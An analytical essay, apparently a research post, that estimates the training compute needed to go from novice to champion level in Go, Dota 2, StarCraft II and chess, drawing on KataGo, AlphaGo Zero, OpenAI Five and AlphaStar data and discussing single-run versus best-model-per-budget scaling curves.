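AlphaGo Zero is now outdated as a way to build a Go program. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimated its training compute at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than any other AI model of its time used. Two years after AlphaGo Zero, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) described KataGo, an open-source program that also starts from random play. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the compute. That saving of 1.7 orders of magnitude is as large as some estimates of the whole human range.

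### The steep estimates

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson divides the 2,800 Elo between an intermediate amateur and the world's best player by the Elo gained per doubling of training compute. Davidson used figures in the AlphaGo Zero paper to find that each doubling added roughly 300 to 700 Elo.

2,800 / 700 = 4 doublings ≈ 1.2 OOMs

2,800 / 300 ≈ 9 doublings ≈ 2.8 OOMs

Davidson rounds this to 1–3 OOMs. Gaining the 1,400 Elo from just below professional level takes 2 to 5 doublings, or about 0.5–1.5 OOMs. Davidson gives the Go estimate more weight than a similar one from language models, because Go ratings allow a firmer comparison with human ability. The estimate depends less on the exact Elo gap than on the Elo gained per doubling. With the 2,500 Elo that the European grades imply, the full range would take 1.1 to 2.5 OOMs.

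Greenblatt's two points imply an even steeper slope. If the hardware stayed the same during the run, compute grew 2.7-fold between hour 15 and hour 40, which is 1.4 doublings or 0.43 OOMs. The program gained 1,600 Elo in that time, or about 1,130 per doubling. Greenblatt converts the gain to about 1.9 standard deviations (SD) of human Go skill. That would be more than 4 SD per OOM, compared with 1.2 in Greenblatt's general estimate.

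Greenblatt discounts the 4 SD figure and guesses 2 to 4 SD per OOM for Go. One reason is that developers usually lower the learning rate late in a run, which causes a jump in strength that has little to do with the extra compute. Another is that the network was probably not the best size for so short a run. Greenblatt also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, moved through the human range much more slowly.

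Another problem is that the hours are counted from the start of the run, including the early ones that bring the program only to amateur level. Jang found that training on 9×9 boards before moving to the full 19×19 board can shorten this phase a lot. If this had removed 10 of AlphaGo Zero's first 15 hours and changed nothing else, the program would have reached 2,400 Elo at hour 5 and 4,000 at hour 30, a sixfold (0.78 OOM) increase in compute. The slope would fall to about 620 Elo per doubling, so a more efficient start makes the human range look wider.

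### The shallow estimates

Christiano guessed that, for networks of about AlphaZero's size and strength, doubling the size of the network is worth about one handicap stone. At that rate, crossing the 10 stones he gives as the range of well-trained players would take 10 doublings, or a network about 1,000 times larger.

Training compute usually grows faster than network size, because a larger network needs more training to make use of its size. The 1,000-fold increase in size would be 3 OOMs of compute if the two grew in proportion, and 6 OOMs if compute grew with the square of size, as Davidson assumes elsewhere in the report. The 0.6 power rule that Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four and Pentago gives 5 OOMs. By the European conversion, the ten grades below the champion are worth about 1,870 Elo, so Christiano's guess works out to about 310 to 620 Elo per OOM.

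That is close to Jones's slope of about 500 Elo per OOM in Hex. At that slope, Davidson's gap of 2,800 Elo would take 5.6 OOMs.

| Slope | Elo per doubling | Elo per OOM | OOMs to gain 2,800 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Greenblatt's reading | 1,130 | 3,760 | 0.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Davidson's high figure | 700 | 2,330 | 1.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Davidson's low figure | 300 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| Hex, Jones | 150 | 500 | 5.6 |
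| Christiano's guess | 95–190 | 310–620 | 4.5–9 |

Every row covers the same gap in Elo, so the estimates differ only because their slopes differ. Greenblatt's two points give a slope about 7 times as steep as the one in Hex, and the two slopes can't both be right for Go at human level.

### KataGo's training history

Data from KataGo, a Go program written by David Wu, can be used to check these slopes. Each KataGo run begins with a small network and replaces it with larger ones as training continues. The project page lists the ratings of networks from the 2020 run, along with the days of self-play behind each one and the number of graphics processors (GPUs) in use at the time. Multiplying the days by the number of GPUs gives a measure of training compute.

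| Days of self-play | GPU-days | Elo | Elo per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 21 | −1,184 | |
| 1.75 | 49 | −280 | 740 |
| 7.5 | 210 | 512 | 380 |
| 15.5 | 450 | 959 | 410 |
| 38.5 | 1,280 | 1,293 | 220 |
| 117 | 4,890 | 1,687 | 200 |

The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, so the human champion's rating has to be estimated. The project page describes KataGo's first serious run, in February 2019, as barely superhuman at best. The next run passed that level after three and a half days, at a rating of about −100, estimated from the listed ratings on either side. If −100 is champion level, the 2020 run reached it after about 70 GPU-days.

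The first network in the table was about 1,100 Elo weaker than that, or about amateur 6 dan. KataGo gained those 1,100 Elo with about 0.5 OOMs of compute in the 2020 run and 0.7 OOMs in the 2019 run. The slopes, 640 and 470 Elo per doubling, are both within Davidson's range and about half of Greenblatt's figure. If these slopes also held for weaker players, the full 2,800 Elo would take 1.3 to 1.8 OOMs. That is an extrapolation, since the list has no network below about 6 dan.

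The slope falls to about 200 Elo per doubling once KataGo is far above the champion, which is not much more than in Hex. This probably explains part of the disagreement, because Christiano's guess concerned networks around AlphaZero's strength, well beyond any human, while Greenblatt's reading covers the range from strong amateur to champion.

Other evidence from KataGo points to a shallower slope in the human range. Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a blog post with the same title as Wu's paper, estimated that anyone with a few GPUs could train a program to amateur-dan level in a day or two, or perhaps 3 to 8 GPU-days. The February 2019 run took up to 245 GPU-days to become barely superhuman, which is 1.5 to 1.9 OOMs more. The gap from 1 dan to the champion is about 1,800 Elo, so the slope would be 280 to 360 Elo per doubling of compute. The blog post's figures are loose,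 but they start from a human grade and don't depend on KataGo's ratings of itself.

Wu's tests of individual techniques also imply a lower slope. Wu repeated the first two days of training six times, removing a different technique each time, and measured how much strength was lost and how much extra training would make up for it. Without global pooling, which lets the network combine information from the whole board, the rating was 176 Elo lower and reaching a given strength took about 1.6 times as much training, which implies about 260 Elo per doubling. The six tests give slopes of 165 to 265 Elo per doubling, at a strength Wu describes as similar to that of human professionals. At those slopes, 2,800 Elo would take 3.2 to 5.1 OOMs of training compute.

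These slopes come from stretches shorter than a doubling, and Wu calls the factors approximate. In one of Wu's variants, strength jumped when a larger network replaced a smaller one, so a slope measured over a short stretch depends on how recently the network grew.

Three of KataGo's techniques, including global pooling, made little difference early in training and more later on. They therefore shifted the curve of strength against training compute to the left and also made it steeper, which narrows the human range. An estimate based on AlphaGo Zero's 2017 methods could differ from one based on KataGo's for this reason alone, even if both were exact.

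The ratings are another source of error. KataGo's developers warn that they come mostly from games between networks of the same run. If such games exaggerate differences in strength, KataGo's strength against people rises more slowly with training compute than its ratings do, and the human range spans more compute than the table shows.

### How much of the strength comes from search

The KataGo ratings also don't account for a large increase in test-time compute. Every network in the table got 1,200 search steps per move, but larger networks use more compute for each step. Wu estimates the compute per step as the number of blocks in the network multiplied by the square of its width. The day-0.75 network had 6 blocks of width 96 and the day-7.5 network had 15 blocks of width 192, so by this estimate the later network used 10 times as much compute per step.

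Between those two days, training compute also grew 10-fold, and the rating rose by about 1,700 Elo. Some of that gain came from the extra compute per move. According to KataGo's website for its public training run, doubling a program's speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 Elo, so a 10-fold difference would add 500 to 830. Subtracting that leaves 870 to 1,200 Elo per OOM of training compute, or 260 to 360 per doubling. At that rate, 2,800 Elo takes 2.3 to 3.2 OOMs. The correction is rough, since the website's figure is for much stronger networks.

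Programs that don't search need far more training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated the human-scale rating of a KataGo network called Latest with different amounts of search.

| Search per move | Estimated rating on the Go Ratings scale |
|---|---|
| None | 2,738 (weak professional) |
| 8 playouts | 3,063 |
| 512 playouts | 4,500 |

A playout is one simulation in the search. The network became superhuman at somewhat more than 128 playouts, and at 512 it was over 600 points above the top human.

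Search therefore takes the same network from weak professional to far above the champion with no additional training. Latest came from the public run that began where the 2020 run ended, so it had at least 6,700 GPU-days of training. That is about 70 times what the 2019 run used to reach champion level with search, yet Latest was still only a weak professional without search. Reaching champion level without search therefore takes at least 1.8 OOMs more training compute than reaching it with search. This fits Greenblatt's guess that Go programs might gain only about 1 SD per OOM without search, compared with 2 to 4 SD with it.

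The KataGo evidence favors a steep slope, though not as steep as Greenblatt's two points imply. For programs that search heavily, a reasonable estimate is 1.5 to 3 OOMs of training compute from intermediate amateur to champion, and 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs from just below professional level to champion. The Hex slope looks too shallow for Go at these levels, but Wu's tests are a reason not to rule it out.

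### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo is still improving, but its newer results are of little use for measuring the human range because all of this progress took place far above the champion's level. Volunteers have run its public training since November 2020 and have contributed more than 106 million training games, compared with 4.2 million in the 2019 run. In August 2026 the project uploaded its first networks based on the transformer, the design behind most language models. KataGo's developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones. The public run's rating graph also can't show how much strength a fixed method gains from more compute, because the volunteers' hardware varies widely and the network design changed several times.

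Jang's rebuild of AlphaGo was closer to what is needed to estimate the slope. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang said the project began as a test of whether scaling laws alone could produce a strong Go program, without KataGo's many special techniques. Jang had not succeeded by the time of the interview. Early on, a bug in the search had spoiled the training data, and scaling curves fitted to bad data are of little use. Jang advised getting a strong program working before measuring how it scales.

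One of the project's experiments shows how such a measurement can fail. *Datasetv4 Scaling Laws* (2026) compared four networks with about 10 million, 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same 6.6 million Go positions. All four reached almost the same best loss, about 2.46, on positions they had not seen. The largest needed 67 times as much compute as the smallest to reach that loss, and the larger networks then got worse as they memorized the training positions.

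That result was caused by a shortage of data, so it doesn't show that extra compute is useless in Go. Even the smallest network had only a sixth of the positions per parameter that it needed under the rules used for language models. Self-play avoids this problem by generating new games as training continues. The experiment also measured how well the networks predicted moves and game results, which doesn't convert directly to Elo.

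Jang's strongest program can't be used to estimate the width either, because it learned by playing against KataGo. Jang estimated that the final training run took about $3,000 of rented computing. Learning from a superhuman opponent avoids much of the computation needed to discover good play, so the program's training compute doesn't show how much is needed to reach the same level from scratch. At the time of the interview, Jang was still testing whether the program could learn without KataGo. In *AutoGo*, the project's code repository, Jang reports preliminary signs that Go networks improve with both training compute and test-time compute, but doesn't give the rate of improvement. The best model there still misjudged which groups of stones were alive.

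Jang suggested repeating Jones's Hex experiment in Go, starting on a 3×3 board and moving to larger ones. If every network had the same search budget and some played people with known grades, the results would show whether Go's slope is really steeper than Hex's.

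## One training run or the best model at each budget

The steepest estimates for Go came from following AlphaGo Zero through one training run, while the slope for Hex came from the best of about 200 networks at each amount of compute. These two ways of plotting skill against training compute can give very different widths for the same game. A single-run width comes from checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save at intervals during one run. A family width comes from separately trained networks, each of a suitable size for its compute budget.

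### An example with three networks

Suppose a developer trains a small, a medium and a large network to play a game in which a novice has 1,000 Elo and the champion has 3,000. These numbers are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Small | Medium | Large | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1,700 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,700 |
| 10²⁰ | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
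| 10²¹ | 1,900 | 2,600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The large network reaches novice level at 10²⁰ FLOP and champion level at 10²¹, so its single-run width is 1 OOM. The compute frontier, shown in the last column, reaches novice level at 10¹⁸ FLOP and champion level at 10²¹, so the family width is 3 OOMs.

The two widths differ because the large network starts late. It needs 100 times as much compute as the small one to reach novice level. In general,

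Family width = single-run width + late start − late finish

where the late start is how many OOMs the run is behind the frontier when it reaches novice level, and the late finish is the same lag at champion level. For the large network, 3 = 1 + 2 − 0.

A single run can also make the human range look too wide. If the medium network kept gaining 200 Elo per OOM, it would reach 3,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The human range measured on that run would be about 4.4 OOMs wide, because the network would need 2 OOMs more compute to reach 3,000 than the best model does.

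With enough model sizes to choose from, each training run touches the frontier (the best model at each budget) at one point. The run's slope is steeper than the frontier's before that point, because it is closing the gap, and shallower afterwards.

### Why the two widths differ

Training compute is the compute per example multiplied by the number of examples, so a network that needs ten times as much compute per example gets a tenth of the experience from the same budget. Early in training, a smaller network's extra experience helps more than a larger network's extra capacity. Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size grew roughly as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, where C is the training compute. At these rates, the best network size for a champion's budget is about 20 times too large for a novice's budget 3 OOMs lower.

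The best network size does not always grow steadily with the compute budget. In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then gave up fighting for the more rewarding skill of entering a dungeon. They suspect this swap needed no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game. A frontier drawn through only a few budgets can miss such a reversal.

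The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, also matters. A high rate brings fast progress but keeps overshooting. Cutting it lets the parameters settle, so strength jumps. Suppose a cut takes a run from 2,700 to 3,000 Elo with 5% more compute. The curve shows a gain of 300 Elo for 0.02 OOMs, but a shorter run with an earlier cut might have gained much of the same strength. Checkpoints from before the cut therefore look weaker than a finished network that used the same compute.

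Developers have made similar learning-rate cuts when training Go programs. In 2019, Wu lowered KataGo's learning rate tenfold about 17.5 days into its 19-day run "to maximize final strength". In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) cut the rate tenfold after every 500,000 training steps and stopped at 1.5 million. Based on the program's win rates, they thought 250,000 steps at each rate might have worked about as well. That would have halved the run and lowered the compute needed to reach its final strength by 0.3 OOMs.

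The choice of stopping point can also distort the width of the human range. Tian and colleagues used matches between checkpoints to choose their final network, which came from step 1.29 million. Counting the compute of the whole run would overstate that network's compute by 16%. Another 500,000 steps at an even lower learning rate brought almost no improvement. Strength also varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next, so one unusually strong or weak checkpoint could shift either end of the range.

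Stopping too early can cause a larger error. In the invented example, a developer who gave up on the large network at 10²⁰ FLOP would rank it last of the three. If they extended the medium network's curve instead, they would put champion level at 10²³ FLOP and the family width at 5 OOMs, when the true width is 3.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice, with networks of different sizes. In their announcement, Silver and Hassabis give the results after three days and then after 40 days, which readers could mistake for two points in a single run. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes the two runs separately.

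| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Network depth | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Duration | 3 days | 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| First learning-rate cut (estimated) | hour 41 | day 5 |

The two networks have the same width, so the deeper one uses about twice as much compute per position. It also played six times as many games, so the longer run used about 12 times as much compute for self-play, close to the 13-fold difference in duration.

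The paper gives the learning-rate schedule in steps, with tenfold cuts after steps 400,000 and 600,000. The times in the table are estimates that assume an even pace. On that basis, the first cut came just after the steep climb that Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured between hours 15 and 40. By hour 36, the program had already overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. The cuts therefore probably explain little of the climb through the human range.

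Network size is a more likely cause. Greenblatt noted that the longer run seems to have taken more compute to reach both 2,400 and 4,000 Elo. The larger network was behind the smaller one throughout the upper human range and pulled ahead only at levels far above the champion, which is the late start from the invented example.

The shorter run is the better guide to the frontier at human level, but its network may also have been too large. KataGo's first network used about a twenty-fourth as much compute per position as the 20-block one, by Wu's estimate. Wu trained each larger network alongside the current one on the same games, and switched to it once its prediction error was as low. This keeps a run closer to the frontier than using one fixed size does, and is probably one reason KataGo's slope from strong amateur to champion was only about half as steep as AlphaGo Zero's.

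The evidence on network size is mixed. Neumann and Gros's rule from Connect Four and Pentago implies that AlphaGo Zero's network was much too small for its budget, in which case the larger network should have pulled ahead early. The comparison between the runs is also flawed because the larger network's first learning-rate cut came about three times as late. That could explain some of its delay in reaching 4,000 Elo, but probably not its delay in reaching 2,400.

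The two runs also show roughly how much a larger budget raises the rating. Between hour 40 of the shorter run and the end of the longer one, compute grew about 21-fold and the rating rose from about 4,000 to 5,185. That is about 900 Elo per OOM, compared with 3,760 between hours 15 and 40 of the shorter run. But this gain lies above the human range, where progress is slower anyway. The program also had different thinking times, 0.4 seconds per move for the first rating and 5 seconds for the second.

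### Intrinsic performance

Video games pose another problem because their scores don't rise evenly with skill. In StarPilot, an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) dealt with this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* by measuring skill in compute. A player's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train some network in the family, whatever its size, to the same average score.

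In the invented example, the large network scores 1,000 Elo after 10²⁰ FLOP. The small network reaches that score with 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the large network's intrinsic performance is 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1% of the compute it has used. For a network on the frontier, intrinsic performance equals the compute used.

The same conversion works for human scores, and it gives the family width directly:

Family width = log₁₀ (champion's intrinsic performance / novice's intrinsic performance)

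The result does not depend on how the game awards points, as long as better players score higher.

Training every size of network at every budget would be expensive, so Hilton and colleagues fitted one equation to the whole learning curves of their networks:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants. If either N or E is small, its term is large and keeps I low, however much the other grows. The equation also implies that the best network size grows as a power of compute. The exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65 in three simple video games, including StarPilot. The fit worked only when it excluded at least the first 1/64 of training.

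Hilton and colleagues used checkpoints from the same runs, although they noted that an accurate measurement can require a separate run for each budget, with its own learning-rate schedule. Tuning that many runs would have been impractical, so they looked for one schedule that suits many budgets, and changed the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Raising it has nearly the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

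An algorithm found the schedule by repeatedly trying to double the batch size and keeping the change if the agent did better. The best batch size grew roughly as E^0.84. With this gradual schedule, the network settles a little at a time and no single cut produces a jump. The schedule beat a fixed batch size at the start and end of training, but sometimes did worse in the middle.

They still consider their exponents uncertain, partly because some of the larger networks in a test on handwritten digits never reached the frontier before training ended. Intrinsic performance also can't rate a player who is better than every network in the family, so it can't measure the full human range in a game where the champion still beats all the programs.

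### A separate run for each budget

Zheng and colleagues used the approach that takes more compute. They first tested 7 learning rates, 7 batch sizes and 4 network sizes at each of 7 budgets, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. From the results, they derived rules for how the best settings change with compute. The best batch size grew with the budget, while the best learning rate stayed almost constant.

They then trained several network sizes at each of six budgets, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, with ten runs for each size. The learning rate fell to zero over every run, and they counted only the final network from each run, so every network they counted had finished its schedule. At each budget they fitted a parabola to Elo against the logarithm of network size and took its peak as the frontier.

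Small errors in network size mattered little. A prediction of the best size at 10¹⁸ FLOP, made using only the smaller budgets, was 31% too large for Starpilot, but the network of that size was only 8 Elo weaker than the best one. In Craftax the prediction was 3% off and the difference was 25 Elo. Estimating family width therefore doesn't require the perfect network at each budget, but it does require avoiding tenfold or larger errors, which a single run can easily contain.

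### Checkpoints of language models

The same problem affects language models. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints from a run of 160 billion tokens with models trained for exactly 20 or 40 billion tokens. At the same token counts, the checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematics problems. *EvoLM* attributes this to the checkpoints being taken before the learning rate had fallen, so they missed the later stages that the shorter runs completed. A curve drawn through such checkpoints is too low at the early end, so it reaches novice level too late and makes the human range look narrower than it is.

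Checkpoints can still be useful for fitting a scaling law because they provide many more data points than final models do. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, refitted such laws with and without checkpoints alongside the final models. Adding checkpoints sometimes gave more stable results that were close to the standard 2022 law, but the benefit depended on other choices in the fitting.

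Comparing models at equal loss avoids part of the problem. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Checkpoints from all three models fell on the same curve when task performance was plotted against loss, but on different curves for most tasks when it was plotted against compute. The result for loss also held for Pythia, a separate set of open models with published checkpoints.

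This suggests a way to estimate a family width from a few runs. A researcher can use the checkpoints to find the losses at which a model matches a novice and then an expert. A scaling law for well-sized models then gives the compute needed to reach each loss. The method has only been shown to work for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many current models gain much of their skill from later reinforcement learning, and the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure those gains well.

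### Which curve to use

The single-run curve shows how fast skill rises during one training run. A developer who wants to test a model before it passes some human level needs to know how far into the run that will happen. In the invented example, the large network goes from novice to champion between 10% and 100% of its compute, so testing only at those two points would miss the levels in between.

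The family curve shows how much Elo a developer can gain by moving to the next larger budget. Suppose a developer's best result at 10²⁰ FLOP is the medium network's 2,400 Elo, and the next budget is 10²¹ FLOP. The family curve gives a gain of 600 Elo, while extending the medium network's own curve gives 200 and using the large network's slope gives 2,000.

Forecasts of how AI will improve as companies spend more should therefore use family widths, since companies usually train a new model when they have a much larger budget. Comparisons between games or other skills should use the same kind of curve for each.

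## Chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2

Three other games with ranked human players offer a check on the Go estimates. In Dota 2, a team video game, the gap between strong players and the world champions is roughly 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, similar to Go. StarCraft II and chess are less informative because their AI systems learned from strong players or programs, and the published ratings of those systems cover only part of the human range.

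### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base in games that last about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five learned the game through self-play, and five copies of one network each controlled a character. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) measures compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days by its match against OG. OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and code. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

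Earlier versions of OpenAI's Dota 2 system reached lower levels of human skill. OpenAI estimated that its model of 6 June 2018 took 11 petaflop/s-days to train. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that the system won two of three games that spring against an amateur team in the 93rd percentile of players and also beat a semi-professional team in the 99th.

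| Version | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 1 × 10²¹ | Beat amateur and semi-professional teams |
| August 2018 | 5 × 10²¹ (estimated) | Lost both games against top players at a major tournament |
| April 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | Beat the world champions |
| Rerun, 2019 | 1.3 × 10²² | Beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games |

The August figure is an estimate based on playing time. According to OpenAI, the run had played about 10,000 years of Dota by that tournament and 45,000 by the match against OG. A few days after the tournament, OpenAI enlarged the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. If compute per year of play grew in proportion to network size, total compute rose about 14-fold between the two events, or 1.1 OOMs. This is the gap, within a single run, between a level just short of the best professionals and that of the world champions.

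The later version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, a gap of 1,200 Elo, or about 320 Elo per doubling of compute. That rate is between KataGo's rate near the human champion's level and its rate far above that level. Games between versions from the same training run may exaggerate the gap.

Going from the June model to the champions took 1.8 OOMs with OpenAI Five but at most 1.1 with Rerun. Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI trained the first system. The game's publisher kept changing the rules and OpenAI kept changing the network, so every two weeks or so the team carried the old network over to the new setup, a process it called surgery. To enlarge a layer, for example, it gave the new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so the larger network played exactly as before but could learn to use the extra units.

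Surgery spared OpenAI more than twenty restarts, but OpenAI Five used five times as much compute as Rerun and ended up weaker. The 770 figure therefore overstates what champion level required by at least 0.7 OOMs. The June model also played an easier game, in which both teams had the same characters. It would have needed more compute to play the final version equally well, so the width from June to Rerun may still be too large. However, Rerun benefited from a year of improvements to the training code, which made the width smaller by lowering compute only at the champion end.

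#### From beginner to champion

Berner and colleagues also rated their agents with TrueSkill, setting random play at 0. A lead of 8.3 points meant winning about 80% of games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. That gap equals about 4,300 Elo, much more than in chess or Go, but it doesn't determine the compute ratio.

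OpenAI's small-scale Dota 2 experiments help to estimate the compute needed to reach beginner level. These runs lasted about a week at an eighth of Rerun's scale, or roughly 2.4 petaflop/s-days if Rerun used compute at a steady rate. They reached a TrueSkill of 175, well above the program that beat beginners. Rerun used about 60 times as much compute in total, so the gap from beginner to champion is around 1.8 OOMs. The true gap could be larger, because the small runs passed beginner level some time before they reached 175, or smaller, because Rerun passed OpenAI Five's level before it stopped.

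Measuring the width from Rerun alone would make it narrower. Rerun's batches were eight times as large as those in the small runs, but it reached 175 only about 2.5 times as fast. It therefore used about three times as much compute to reach that level, which moves the start of the range up by 0.5 OOMs.

OpenAI Five's learning curve has a similar bias. Berner and colleagues rated every checkpoint on the final version of the game, including those trained on older versions. This makes the old checkpoints look weaker than they were, so OpenAI Five appears to reach each lower human level later than it did.

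The compute figures count only the chips that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest was spent on playing the training games. Leaving out the other costs changes the width only if the 30% share shifted during training.

It is also unclear exactly when OpenAI Five reached champion level. Two games are weak evidence, but they were the last of 12 straight wins against four professional teams, starting in October 2018. The run had used about 600 petaflop/s-days by December, only 0.1 OOMs less than in April, so choosing a date that winter would hardly change the width. The champion level here is for a simplified game, in which OpenAI Five played with only 17 of the 117 characters and relied on hand-written rules to buy items.

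An earlier OpenAI bot, which played one-on-one Dota, crossed most of the human range in about two months. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* reports that the bot first beat a tester near the 15th percentile in early June and beat a top professional 10–0 on 9 August. Training the whole model took 8 petaflop/s-days. The bot improved through the developers' work as well as added compute, so these dates don't show how much compute separates the two skill levels.

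### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested DeepMind's AlphaStar at three stages of its training by having it play anonymously against people on the game's public ladder.

| Stage | Rating on the ladder | Position among ranked players |
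|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human games only | 3,699 | Top 16% |
| After 27 days of league training | | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days of league training | 5,835 to 6,275, depending on the race played | Top 0.15% |

League training is a form of self-play with many opponents. Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so DeepMind trained 12 agents at once. Three main agents had to beat all the others, and the other nine looked for weaknesses. Each agent used 32 of Google's TPU chips, so the league had used about 10,400 chip-days after 27 days and 16,900 after 44.

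The last two stages are therefore only 0.2 OOMs apart and effectively part of a single run. If skill on the ladder follows a bell curve, AlphaStar gained about 0.4 SD between them, or 1.9 SD per OOM. That is close to the low end of Greenblatt's guess of 2 to 4 SD for Go. The true slope is probably lower, because DeepMind stopped the 27-day test while the agent's rating was still rising.

The final version was also not quite at champion level. Its best rating, 6,275, was slightly below the 6,336 of Dario Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project. A preliminary version had won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional in December 2018. But that version could see more of the map at once and had fewer limits on its actions, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race.

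#### The effect of starting from human games

AlphaStar was already better than 84% of ranked players when league training began. It had first learned to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then trained on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. It therefore passed through the lower part of the human range entirely by imitation.

The width from the 84th percentile to the final version is 1 OOM if imitation used 10% of the total compute, and 2 OOMs if it used 1%. The upper end could also include compute for the whole league instead of one agent, since the main agents owed part of their skill to the other agents. That would add 1.1 OOMs.

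Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human games mattered in a smaller experiment on one map. With that experiment's training budget, an agent trained without human data scored 149 on their internal scale, below the game's weakest built-in opponent at 418. Imitation alone scored 936, and reinforcement learning that kept using human data throughout scored 1,540. According to DeepMind (2019), an early imitation agent won 95% of its games against the strongest standard built-in opponent, which plays at about the level of a human in the gold league.

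Starting from human games tends to make the human range look wider. Suppose, for illustration, that learning from scratch takes 100 units of compute to reach amateur level and another 100 to reach champion level. The range is then 0.3 OOMs wide. If imitation reaches amateur level with 1 unit and getting from there to champion level still takes 100, the range widens to 2 OOMs, even though total compute has roughly halved. The range also widens when a better training method shortens only the early part of a Go run.

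The choice of human games also affects where the system starts between novice and champion, though it may not set a firm limit on the system's skill. *Transcendence* (2024) reports that chess models trained only on games by players below a chosen rating can outperform those players.

### Chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to play chess without search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. The training data were 15 billion such estimates made by Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses search.

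All three networks trained for 10 million steps of 4,096 examples. The compute figures below use the formula 6 × N × D, with 79 tokens per example.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Elo in a tournament of programs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 2,025 |
| 136 million | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2,259 |
| 270 million | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2,299 |

The slope of about 185 Elo per OOM comes from comparing separately trained networks. At that rate, the 2,080 Elo gap between a beginner (about 800) and the highest human rating on record (2,882) would take 11 OOMs of training compute. Beginner-level chess would then need only about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than Jones's networks needed to start improving on a 3×3 Hex board. The slope must therefore be much steeper at lower levels, where Ruoss and colleagues have no networks.

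The slope is shallow partly because the networks were trained to copy a teacher rated only 2,711 in the same tournament. They were all trained for the same length, which probably gave the smallest one more training than suited its size and so made the slope steeper. A family with training length better matched to size would probably reach 2,025 with less compute and have an even shallower slope.

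Data also limited these networks. Training a 9-million-parameter network on about 30 times as many examples added roughly 240 Elo. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports a similar limit for a model trained on human games. Doubling the model's size had little effect on how well it predicted human moves, because there were too few training games.

#### Training compute hidden in the data

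Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, got more strength from less compute by changing how the network represents the relations between squares. Their 6-million-parameter network reached an Elo rating of 2,105 after roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. It was stronger than the 9-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues and used about a twentieth of the training compute. Their 243-million-parameter network reached 2,347 after 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a gain of only 240 Elo over the smaller network for 2.2 OOMs more compute.

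These figures leave out the compute used to generate the training games. An older network of about 100 million parameters generated them by self-play, with 600 search steps per move. If each step took one pass through the network, generating the 500 million games for the larger model took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 500 times the compute used to train on them. The chess curve therefore omits most of the computation that found good moves. The same problem arises with the work of Ruoss and colleagues, for which Stockfish labeled positions using the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor.

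#### Ratings, time limits and search

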